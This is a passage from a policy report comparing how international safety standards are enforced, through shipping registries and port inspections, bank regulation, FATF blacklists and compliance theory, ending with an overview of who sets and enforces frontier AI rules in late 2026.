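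Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). The latest round ended on 13 November with member states again promising to finish, this time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

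Even then, 60 countries would have to ratify the agreement before it took effect. WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 ratifications and entered into force 21 months after its adoption. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would become binding in early 2029, nine years after COVID-19 began to spread around the world.

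## Regulatory arbitrage and flags of convenience

A common standard helps less if some countries barely apply it and firms can choose to be regulated there. Regulatory arbitrage means moving a firm, asset or activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules or enforcement. BCCI did this by making Luxembourg its formal home while doing most of its business elsewhere. The practice has the longest history in shipping, where shipowners have been able to choose their regulator for about a century.

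### Why enforcement is uneven

Some governments lack the capacity to enforce a standard. Thailand's aviation authority, for example, had too few technical officers. Other governments could enforce the standard but don't, as when Japan's nuclear regulator let TEPCO leave its sea defences unchanged. A few sell light enforcement by charging foreign firms for registrations or licences that carry few requirements.

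The reason for weak enforcement affects which remedy will work. Training and money can help a government that lacks inspectors. A government that lacks the will to enforce needs pressure from voters or from abroad. If it earns money from being lax, other countries may have to make its registration less useful to the companies that buy it. These cases can be hard to tell apart, because a government that sells light enforcement can claim it can't afford more inspectors.

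Such a business can be profitable even when it does far more harm than good. Suppose a small country registers 50 old tankers at $20,000 a year each and rarely inspects them. It earns $1 million, and the owners save $10 million on repairs and insurance. If each tanker has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a spill costing $500 million, the expected damage is $25 million a year, nearly all of it on other countries' coasts. The world as a whole loses $15 million a year, but the country gains $1 million and the shipowners gain $9 million after fees.

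Governments can earn very little from their ship registries. The Cook Islands expected about NZ$66,000 a year from its registry, even though some 50 ageing tankers in the Russian oil trade joined it in 2024. A government that earns so little may have little to lose by closing its registry, and it may not know much about what the registry is doing.

### How a ship gets its flag

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. It requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state but does not define the term. On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registered it. Another government that suspects poor oversight can report the ship to the flag state, which must investigate.

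Guinea seized the *Saiga*, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, in 1997. It later argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality without a genuine link between the ship and its flag state. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in 1999. It held that the genuine link requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively and does not give other states a ground for challenging a registration.

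Open registries, which critics call flags of convenience, accept ships whose owners have little connection with the country whose flag they fly. Before the United States entered the Second World War, American ships used Panama's flag to get around a US law that kept American-flagged ships out of the war zone, according to RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*. After the war, Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted owners with low taxes and lighter rules, despite objections from trade unions.

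Open registries now dominate shipping. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN trade and development agency UNCTAD, shows that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands held about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity at the start of 2026. Greek companies own the largest fleet of any country, yet ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts 789 ships under the Greek flag, against about 5,400 under Liberia's. Liberia and the Marshall Islands also outsource the running of their registries to American companies based in Virginia.

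### What happened to safety

Open registries gained a bad reputation in the 1960s and 1970s. The *Torrey Canyon*, which ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, and the *Amoco Cadiz*, which broke up off Brittany in 1978, both flew the Liberian flag. Two wrecks are weak evidence about a large fleet, but these helped persuade European governments that they could not leave safety to flag states.

The current record is mixed. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) gives inspection results for European and Canadian ports from 2023 to 2025, including how often inspectors detained a ship for serious deficiencies. The rates below come from those counts.

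| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | Performance list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
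| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Malta, an open registry, did as well as Greece, and the Marshall Islands did almost as well. Panama did noticeably worse, and Cameroon's rate was more than five times Panama's. An inspector therefore learns much less from knowing that a registry is open than from knowing which registry it is.

These figures are detention rates, not accident rates. Inspectors deliberately pick risky ships, and registries have different mixes of ships. In 2025 inspectors detained 6.8% of the general cargo ships they inspected but 2% of container ships, so a registry with many old cargo ships will have a higher detention rate even if it supervises them well.

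The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' association, also rates the big open registries highly. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that each of the five largest had at most one negative mark across 19 criteria. Shipowners have an interest in defending the flags they use, but the port inspections broadly support these ratings.

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre argued in *Flagging Standards* (2006) that competition among registries had led to a race to the middle. The larger registries raised their standards because port inspections and union pressure made a flag with a poor record expensive for shipowners, but they still offered cheaper terms than most traditional maritime countries.

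### Inspection in port

A ship that enters a foreign port comes under the port country's authority, whatever its flag. Through port state control, that country's officials check ships against international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. They also apply the main conventions to ships registered in countries that never joined them, so owners gain no advantage in port by registering their ships there.

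Fourteen European countries agreed in 1982 to coordinate their ship inspections (Paris MoU, 2026). Their agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, is voluntary. The organisation that grew out of it now has 27 active members, including Canada. The EU later built a binding directive on the memorandum, as the Council of the European Union notes, so most members now have to carry out the inspections by law.

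Members share a database that recalculates every ship's risk overnight, using its type, age, flag, owner's record and inspection history. The calculation also includes the ship's classification society, a private organisation that surveys ships and often issues certificates on the flag state's behalf. A ship with five or more risk points counts as high risk. An oil tanker over 12 years old gets two points for its type and one for its age. Flying Cameroon's flag adds two more, which brings it to five. The same tanker under Liberia's flag would have three points and count as standard risk, provided the rest of its record was clean.

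The difference affects the owner's costs. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025) explains that high-risk ships are due for inspection six months after their last inspection, standard-risk ships after 12 months and low-risk ships after 36. Inspectors start with the certificates and the ship's general condition, and inspect more closely if they find signs of problems. They can hold a dangerous ship until the owner fixes it.

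A ship that is detained repeatedly is banned from every port in the region. A first ban lasts at least three months and a second at least 12. A third lasts at least 24 months and becomes permanent unless the owner meets strict conditions, including moving the ship to a flag on the white list. A ban still applies after a change of flag or owner, which would otherwise be the most obvious way to evade it.

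In 2025, Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans. The detention rate was 4.18%, up from about 3% in 2019. The Paris MoU could not trace the rise to any one kind of fault. It is concerned that standards may be slipping, though better targeting of substandard ships would also raise the rate.

### The white, grey and black lists

The published lists put pressure on flag states as well as shipowners. The Paris MoU grades each flag with at least 30 inspections over three years. It allows a detention rate of 7%, plus or minus a margin for chance:

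**Limits = 0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))**

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit for its number of inspections goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. For Panama's 5,731 inspections, the limits are 433 and 369. Its ships had 338 detentions, so it is on the white list.

The 7% allowance is generous, since the average rate is about 4%. Panama is worse than average but still gets the top grade, as do 39 other flags. Another 19 flags are on the grey list and ten are on the black list. A revised method is due in July 2027.

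Other regions run similar schemes, with different results. The average detention rate in the Black Sea scheme was 6.78% in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. The rate alone cannot show whether the ships there are worse or the inspectors stricter.

### Audits of flag states

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes the rules for shipping, also audits governments. It began with voluntary audits and made them mandatory in 2016. The auditors examine whether a state has the laws, staff and procedures to meet its duties under the main conventions, much as ICAO's do in aviation. But IMO does not publish a score for each country as ICAO does, so banks, cargo owners and journalists have little information for judging how well a state meets its duties.

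The Paris MoU gives the audits some practical force, because a ship can qualify as low risk only if its flag is on the white list and the flag state has undergone an IMO audit. The audit counts whatever the auditors found. All 40 flags on the white list currently meet the audit requirement, so it excludes none of them.

Gabon has had an IMO audit too. It had handed its registry to a company in the United Arab Emirates in 2018, and by 2024 the registry was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage because tankers evading sanctions were joining it. The EU and Britain sanctioned the company in July 2025. An audit can establish whether a government has the means to supervise ships, but it is less likely to reveal that the government, or a contractor using its name, does not intend to supervise them.

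### The sanctions-evading fleet

Port inspections work only on ships that call at ports where officials want to inspect them. In late 2022, Western governments barred their firms from helping to ship Russian crude sold above a set price, and a large fleet that avoids such ports has grown since then. These ships are often old, and their owners are hard to identify. Many carry oil from Russia, Iran or Venezuela, sometimes transferring it between ships at sea. They may pass close to European coasts without stopping, and the Paris MoU acknowledges that they then fall outside its system.

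Western governments have pressed registries to remove these ships. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that Panama and other cooperative registries have removed hundreds. Owners responded by moving to smaller registries, often changing flag several times, or by claiming a flag that no government had granted. The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes major reform of ship registration process* (2026) reports that fraudsters had misused the flags of nearly 40 states in the year to April 2026.

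Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking data, and press reports on its research give two measures of the fraud.

| | End of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships with false flags in IMO's database | 470 | 550 | 580 |
| Tankers broadcasting the flag of a fraudulent registry | 285 | 290 | 275 |

The count in the first row covers ships of all kinds and is still rising. The count in the second may have levelled off after growing by almost 45% during 2025, according to Naftemporiki's *False flags and fraudulent registries on the rise*. Forty-five of the tankers in the 2025 count claimed the flag of the Netherlands Antilles, a country that dissolved in 2010.

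Iran may account for more of the false flags than Russia, though Russia gets most of the attention. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* cites Windward's estimate that 62% of about 430 tankers in the Iranian trade are falsely flagged. That would be about 267 ships, close to Windward's total for all trades, though some tankers may carry oil for both countries.

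Breaching Western sanctions does not in itself breach safety rules, and many governments do not recognise the sanctions. Chinese and Indian refiners have been the main buyers of Russian crude since 2022, so their ports have a commercial reason to let the tankers in. But there is good evidence that the ships are also dangerous. Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting* reports that 356 of the 529 falsely flagged ships IMO counted in early 2026 had no classification society, so about two-thirds had neither a real flag state nor a recognised surveyor checking the hull.

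A false flag also creates a legal risk for the owner, because it leaves the ship stateless, and navies can board a stateless ship without asking a flag state. Schuler (2026), in *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry*, counted nine such interdictions in just over eight weeks. The report cites Windward's forecast that at least 120 falsely flagged tankers would move to the Russian flag in the following months. A tanker with a genuine Russian registration is much harder to board, since Russia is willing to protect it. Pressure on the registries had led owners to use false flags, and the seizures then gave them a reason to register with a powerful state that would protect their ships.

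In April 2026, IMO's legal committee approved guidelines that advise registries to check documents and owners more carefully. The guidelines may help an honest registry that criminals have deceived. But UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) described the planned guidelines as non-mandatory, and a registry that makes money by skipping these checks can ignore them.

### Whether banks seek out lighter rules

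Banks can move money abroad, though they cannot change their home country as easily as a ship changes its flag. Houston, Lin and Ma's *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012) compared bank flows from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007 with differences in national rules, such as capital requirements and limits on what banks may do. It found that banks sent more money to countries with lighter regulation.

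The effect was significantly stronger when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. Lax rules alone did not attract much money, presumably because banks also want to be repaid. AI developers might be similarly reluctant to move to a country with light rules but without chips, power and skilled staff.

In *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play* (2013), Ongena, Popov and Udell studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries, mostly in central and eastern Europe. They asked whether rules in a bank's home country affected how risky its foreign borrowers were. Banks whose home countries restricted their activities more tightly had lower lending standards abroad. Higher capital requirements at home had a similar but weaker effect. Both effects were stronger where home supervision was less efficient.

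A strict rule at home may therefore push some risk into other countries. Neither study can fully separate the effect of regulation from other differences between countries, and both mostly cover the years before Basel III. Still, the second finding supports the Basel Committee's insistence that home supervisors examine a bank's foreign business as well as its domestic business.

### When standards rise instead

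Cross-border business can also spread stricter rules. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) examined 916 cross-border and 7,297 domestic bank takeovers announced from 1995 to 2012. Cross-border buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than the countries of the banks they bought, which looks like arbitrage. But share prices rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country, perhaps because investors expected the new owner to run the bank better. Karolyi and Taboada thought this fitted a benign explanation better than a destructive one.

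David Vogel, another political scientist, described a "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Carmakers that had to meet California's strict emission rules to sell there had less reason to oppose the same rules elsewhere. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) tested the idea on labour rights in 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Countries that exported to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger labour laws themselves, but the link to how they treated workers in practice was weaker. ICAO's audits show a similar gap between countries' aviation laws and their inspections.

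### The lists of the Financial Action Task Force

Banks and investors can impose the penalty in place of officials. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it now also covers the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. Its 40 recommendations are not legally binding, but teams of experts from other countries assess how well each government has followed them in law and in practice.

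FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", while the country carries out an agreed plan. The black list is for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, and FATF asks governments to take special precautions against them. FATF does not ask for extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country, but banks often make them anyway. Because these checks cost money, a bank may decide that a small client in a listed country is no longer worth keeping.

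Julia Morse studied this pressure in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). She tracked when countries criminalized terrorist financing in line with FATF's standard, and found that countries FATF had listed were more likely to do so than similar unlisted countries. She argues that the list works because banks and investors treat it as a credible warning about risk. Her main measure is the passage of laws, so her findings are weaker evidence of whether police and courts used them.

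Estimates of the financial damage from grey-listing vary. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) examined international payment messages and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an IMF study of 89 emerging and developing countries, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. But Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no general effect on cross-border bank flows. Countries often already have political or economic trouble when they are listed, which makes the effect of the listing hard to isolate.

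FATF's pressure also harms people other than the officials responsible. Banks that want to avoid risk may close the accounts of charities and of firms that send migrants' wages home, and some governments have used FATF's rules as a pretext for harassing non-profit groups that criticise them. FATF has acknowledged both problems. Getting off the grey list can take years. South Africa was on it from February 2023 until October 2025, and left after reforms to its investigations and prosecutions.

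Critics also complain of bias, because FATF has never grey-listed a G7 country. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for failing to find out who really owns companies, a gap that money launderers everywhere could use. Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted all American companies from the requirement. A bank in New York is unlikely to suffer for this as a bank in Johannesburg did, partly because few foreign banks can do without the dollar.

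FATF changed its selection rules in October 2024. It now gives priority to its own members, rich countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets, and it will usually not select the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. This should spare some poor countries a penalty they can't afford, but it does not make banks any more willing to penalise a powerful country.

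## Why compliance differs among the regimes

The Financial Action Task Force's lists hurt a country because banks and investors act on them. In aviation, the American and European markets create similar pressure, but there is little comparable pressure in nuclear safety or public health. Firms' need for foreign markets is one of six conditions that could make a government more likely to apply an international standard properly.

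### Six conditions for compliance

The ratings in this table are judgements drawn from each regime's record, not measurements.

| Condition | Civil aviation | Banking | Nuclear safety | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed measure of safety | Strong: fatal accidents per flight | Partial: capital ratios, which gave little warning of several failures | Weak: serious accidents are too rare to compare countries | Weak: recorded deaths depend on how well a country counts them |
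| Violations visible to outsiders | Partial: foreign inspectors can check an aircraft more easily than the authority behind it | Partial: anyone can read the rules, but few people see how supervisors apply them | Weak: the treaty's debates are confidential | Partial: travellers and foreign laboratories may reveal an outbreak |
| Firms that need foreign markets | Strong for international airlines | Strong for large banks | Weak: plants sell their power mostly at home | Weak: the main duties fall on governments |
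| Harm that falls partly on the violator | Strong | Partial: shareholders and taxpayers lose, but so do foreign banks | Strong | Strong, but reporting an outbreak is also costly |
| A national regulator with staff and independence | Varies widely | Mostly strong among Basel members, weaker elsewhere | Varies: independence is less secure than expertise | Weak in many poor countries |
| An outside check with consequences | Strong where US or EU flights are at stake | Partial: a host country can refuse a foreign bank, but poor grades carry no penalty | Weak | Weak |

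Aviation does best, but mainly for international flights.

Violators suffer some of the harm they cause in all four regimes, so that harm explains little of the difference in compliance. A government that neglects reactor safety endangers its own people first, yet this did not prevent the Fukushima disaster. The people who save money on safety are often not the ones who suffer later. Disasters are also rare, so a badly protected plant can run for decades without trouble, giving officials little warning.

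The visibility of compliance varies more among the regimes. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points out that scholars have long valued international institutions for supplying information about compliance, but have done little to specify how the institutions supply it. Methods can differ widely even within one organisation. The IAEA, for example, runs both compulsory safeguards inspections and voluntary safety missions.

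### Unable or unwilling

Scholars disagree about whether governments that break international rules are mostly unable or mostly unwilling to follow them.

On the managerial view, most governments intend to comply with treaties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states spend years shaping treaties to suit their interests, and that officials then follow the rules largely by routine. When states fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time it takes to change an economy. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of those chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. The managerial remedy is therefore assistance, clearer rules and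 discussion, with little use of punishment.

Chayes and Chayes also think a treaty can survive a good deal of rule-breaking. They compare it to an American highway where drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police mostly leave them alone. How much rule-breaking a regime can tolerate depends on the stakes. A late notice that a country's rules differ from ICAO's seldom endangers anyone, but a government that hides a new virus can expose every other country to it.

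Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but explain it differently, arguing that governments can choose treaties that require little of them. They give the example of a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. Those orchestras may have chosen easier music. They therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

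A deep treaty usually offers more to gain by cheating. In a simple version of their model, partners punish a cheat by suspending cooperation for *n* years, and the treaty holds if:

**One-off gain from cheating ≤ yearly benefit of cooperation × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)**

Here *d* is the present value of one dollar received a year from now, which Downs and colleagues set at 0.95. Suppose a country gains $10 million a year from cooperation. If it could gain $18 million by cheating, two years of punishment would deter it, because it would lose about $18.5 million. If it could gain $100 million, deterring it would take 15 years of punishment. Above $190 million, even permanent punishment would not be enough.

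In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but no threat of retaliation can sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions. Downs and colleagues also concede that their argument loses its force if governments are seldom tempted to cheat, and the two views differ mainly on whether that is so.

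Both sides cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers, which the political scientist Ronald Mitchell studied. Limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea had little success between 1954 and 1978. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. An inspector can find a missing tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, which supports the managerial emphasis on openness. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues doubt that openness would have worked without that threat. Visibility and penalties increased together, so it is unclear from this case how much each contributed.

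### Which regimes support which view

Banking is the best evidence for the enforcement view. Basel Committee members have capable supervisors, and the 72.5% output floor is clear. The American proposal to omit the floor and the EU's exemptions were deliberate choices. Lack of capacity matters more outside the committee, where some governments adopted complex rules that their supervisors struggled to apply.

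Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of committed states might agree on deeper rules and enforce them, though they are unsure whether regimes must choose between depth and wide membership. The Basel Committee fits this model only in part, because it has a small membership and demanding rules but no penalties.

Compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety seems to be high because its obligations are easy to meet. The parties answered 96% of one another's questions on time in the 2026 review, but under the treaty they mostly have to report and discuss. After Fukushima they declined to add a binding duty on reactor design, while the EU, which has a court to enforce its rules, adopted a similar one. Penalties might make regulators less candid, but this is hard to test because the debates are confidential.

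Aviation supports both views. Mexico used American experts to correct its faults, as the managerial view recommends, while Kyrgyzstan suspended airlines to get off the EU's list. Thailand's shortage of technical officers could fit either view, because a government with more to lose will probably find the money to hire more.

Neither assistance nor penalties fit public health well. Assistance can help the many countries that lack laboratories and trained staff, but it doesn't protect them from the consequences of reporting an outbreak. South Africa had the laboratories, reported Omicron promptly and then faced travel bans. A penalty for hiding an outbreak would have to be worse for a government than the bans it hopes to avoid. Compensating countries that report early would reduce the temptation to hide outbreaks, without anyone having to detect and punish concealment.

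Ambiguous wording is a less convincing excuse for noncompliance when negotiators chose it, as they often do. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that drafters cover disagreements with wording that each party can read in its own way. The health regulations' article on extra travel restrictions and the nuclear convention's clause on closing unsafe plants both allow differing readings. Such wording makes a high compliance rate easier to achieve and therefore less informative.

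### What public ratings can do

A rating can put pressure on a government even without an automatic penalty. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which has graded countries since 2001. They suggest that a poor grade can give campaigners an argument, embarrass the responsible minister and alarm investors.

When the State Department's trafficking reports began, fewer than 10% of countries had made all forms of trafficking a crime, and about 70% later did so. Kelley and Simmons compared countries from 2000 to 2011, adjusting for factors such as civil liberties and the laws of neighbouring states, and found that a country in the report was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law in a given year as one outside it. They found no general sign that the State Department had singled out countries that were about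 to change their laws anyway.

Money was only part of the explanation. Since 2004 the grades have affected access to American aid, but because of waivers and existing sanctions, countries rarely lost money over a poor grade. *From Scrutiny to Shame* (2012), an earlier study of the same reports, found that aid strengthened the effect of a bad grade, but that inclusion in the report and a bad grade each had a separate effect. This favors ICAO's practice of publishing scores over the IAEA's reluctance to produce any.

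Kelley and Simmons call the trafficking grades "hardly scientific" and accept that their statistics cannot prove causation. They measure whether a country passes a law, which they acknowledge is easier than enforcing it. They also argue that a rating's influence depends on the issuer's standing, so a less powerful or less trusted body might not get the same response.

Voters may not respond to rankings as officials do. After the State Department moved Israel from the top tier to the second in its 2021 trafficking ranking, Efrat and Yair (2022), in *International rankings and public opinion*, ran an experiment with 1,135 Israelis. Learning of the demotion had little effect on support for stronger action against trafficking. Among respondents falsely told that Israel had fallen to the bottom tier, support was nine percentage points lower than in the control group. This backlash nearly disappeared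 when respondents were also told that certain developing countries had received the same grade.

A survey in one country cannot show how the public would react elsewhere, and this one measured opinions, not policy. Israeli officials had stepped up their efforts after the country received a real bottom-tier rating in 2001. Ratings may therefore work better through ministries and firms than through public opinion. Efrat and Yair recount that Thai banking and industry associations demanded new laws after the Financial Action Task Force blacklisted Thailand. Airlines and banks have similar reasons to lobby for better oversight, while a power company with no foreign customers has far fewer.

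### Why laws run ahead of practice

A government only has to pass a law once, and outsiders can easily read it. Enforcing the law costs money every year and angers particular domestic firms, and outsiders need staff on the ground to see whether it is happening. A government under foreign pressure will therefore usually change its laws before it improves enforcement. ICAO's audit scores fit this pattern.

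A country can fall short of a standard without acting in bad faith. Chayes and Chayes point out that passing legislation may be enough for formal compliance, but a working regulator also needs scientific judgement, capable officials and money. Even rich countries can fail to enforce their own rules. The United States and West Germany both had export controls on sensitive nuclear technology, yet inspectors found that Iraq's weapons programme had used suppliers from both.

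Good enforcement is no use if the standard is too weak. Members of the International Whaling Convention kept to their quotas, according to Chayes and Chayes, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Credit Suisse likewise met its capital and liquidity requirements shortly before it had to be rescued.

### Why powerful states escape penalties

Punishing another country also hurts the country that does it, and a small country can rarely bear the losses from penalising a large market. Downs and colleagues quote Chayes and Chayes's objection that only major powers can impose sanctions alone, which makes the legitimacy of such sanctions "deeply suspect". The objection is fair, but sanctions may still work against the countries subject to them.

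Governments may also prefer weak penalties because they expect to break the rules themselves. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders set trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them protect a domestic industry when it demands help. The Basel Committee's grades carry no penalty, so its members have similar freedom, whether or not they intended it.

Regimes that rely on a large market for enforcement have difficulty enforcing standards against the country that controls that market. The FAA's ratings are effective because so many airlines want to fly to the United States, and for the same reason few governments would want to penalise the FAA. Powerful countries are not completely protected, however. Many countries grounded the American-built 737 MAX before the United States did, and Russia stayed out of ICAO's 2026 Council election, a decision Ukraine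 attributed to foreign pressure. In both cases several governments acted at about the same time, so none had to confront a major power alone.

### The limits of four cases

Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but there are only four regimes to compare, so many explanations will fit the record equally well. The conditions also tend to occur together. Aviation, for example, has both firms that need foreign markets and an outside check with consequences, but the main consequence is losing those markets, so the comparison cannot show what either condition would achieve alone.

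All four regimes have also survived. Downs and colleagues describe one that did not, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20% heavier than announced, and neither ambiguity nor lack of capacity can explain that. Leaving out failed regimes like this one could make penalties seem less necessary than they are.

Compliance is difficult to compare. Chayes and Chayes ask how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Similarly, ICAO's average score of 69% and the nuclear convention's 96% response rate do not show that governments take nuclear safety more seriously than aviation safety. Hindsight also distorts the ratings, because anyone who knows about Fukushima will judge Japan's old regulator more harshly than the visiting experts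 did in 2007.

Comparisons within a regime are more informative because more conditions stay the same. India and Mexico regained their American aviation ratings in less than two and a half years, while their airlines were still flying to the United States. Thailand, whose airlines had no US service after 2015, took about a decade. This is some evidence that market access matters, but the three countries also differed in their politics and in the faults they had to correct. A better test would compare how quickly many aviation authorities fixed the problems found in audits with how much their airlines depended on American and European routes.

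## Who sets and enforces frontier AI rules in late 2026

Frontier AI developers want foreign customers, as airlines and large banks do, but governments have not agreed on an international standard for AI developers to meet. Some steps of the five-step chain exist in particular places, but nobody has built the fourth, an outside check on the regulator.

| Step | Frontier AI in December 2026 | How complete |
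|---|---|---|
| 1. An international body writes a standard | Companies, the EU and standards organisations have each written partial rules | No common standard for frontier models |
| 2. States adopt it in law | The EU, China and a few US states have written laws of their own | Partial, with no shared text behind them |
| 3. A regulator applies the law to firms | The European Commission, China's internet regulator and US state officials | Working or starting up in those places |
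| 4. Someone outside checks the regulator | Nobody | Empty |
| 5. Failure has consequences | Firms can face fines or restrictions | Empty for states |

### Who writes the standards

Most of the detailed safety rules for frontier models come from their developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework. Each framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving expert help to someone building a biological weapon, and describes how the company tests for them and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. But each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite its framework.

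Companies also decide who may use models that are good at finding security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both check the identity of these users, but each has its own criteria for trusting or suspending them, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest thing to a detailed public standard. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks before they release a model and to report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, although the Act still binds it.

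The formal standards bodies have concentrated on problems other than frontier AI. In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can certify that a company has the right procedures, but the certificate does not mean that a particular model is safe. European standards bodies are working mainly on the AI Act's "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and they missed their original 2025 deadline. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the IEC's secretary-general, Philippe Metzger, says that a more fragmented world has made consensus much harder to reach.

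The lack of a common standard matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can run it. Developers cannot recall a model after release, and users can remove its built-in safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of these models, found large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries.

### What national AI institutes can do

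Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models before release. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) points out that they do so under voluntary agreements with the developers.

Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members have run several joint tests, in which they examine the same models and compare results. If one institute finds that a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks and another finds 60%, the second may have given the model more attempts or better tools. Joint tests can expose such differences, which regulators would need to resolve before writing a common limit into law. But the network does not approve models, and its findings do not bind any company.

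Voluntary access to frontier models can be withdrawn, as Britain found in September 2026. The Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. When Bloomberg asked him how long the new arrangement would last, he said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Britain's institute is the best-funded of its kind, so smaller countries are unlikely to have a stronger position.

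### Regulators with power over companies

Several governments can penalise a developer, but their powers differ greatly.

| Place | Main rules | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, with Commission enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
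| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| US federal government | Voluntary White House accord of September 2026 | No formal enforcer | None specified |
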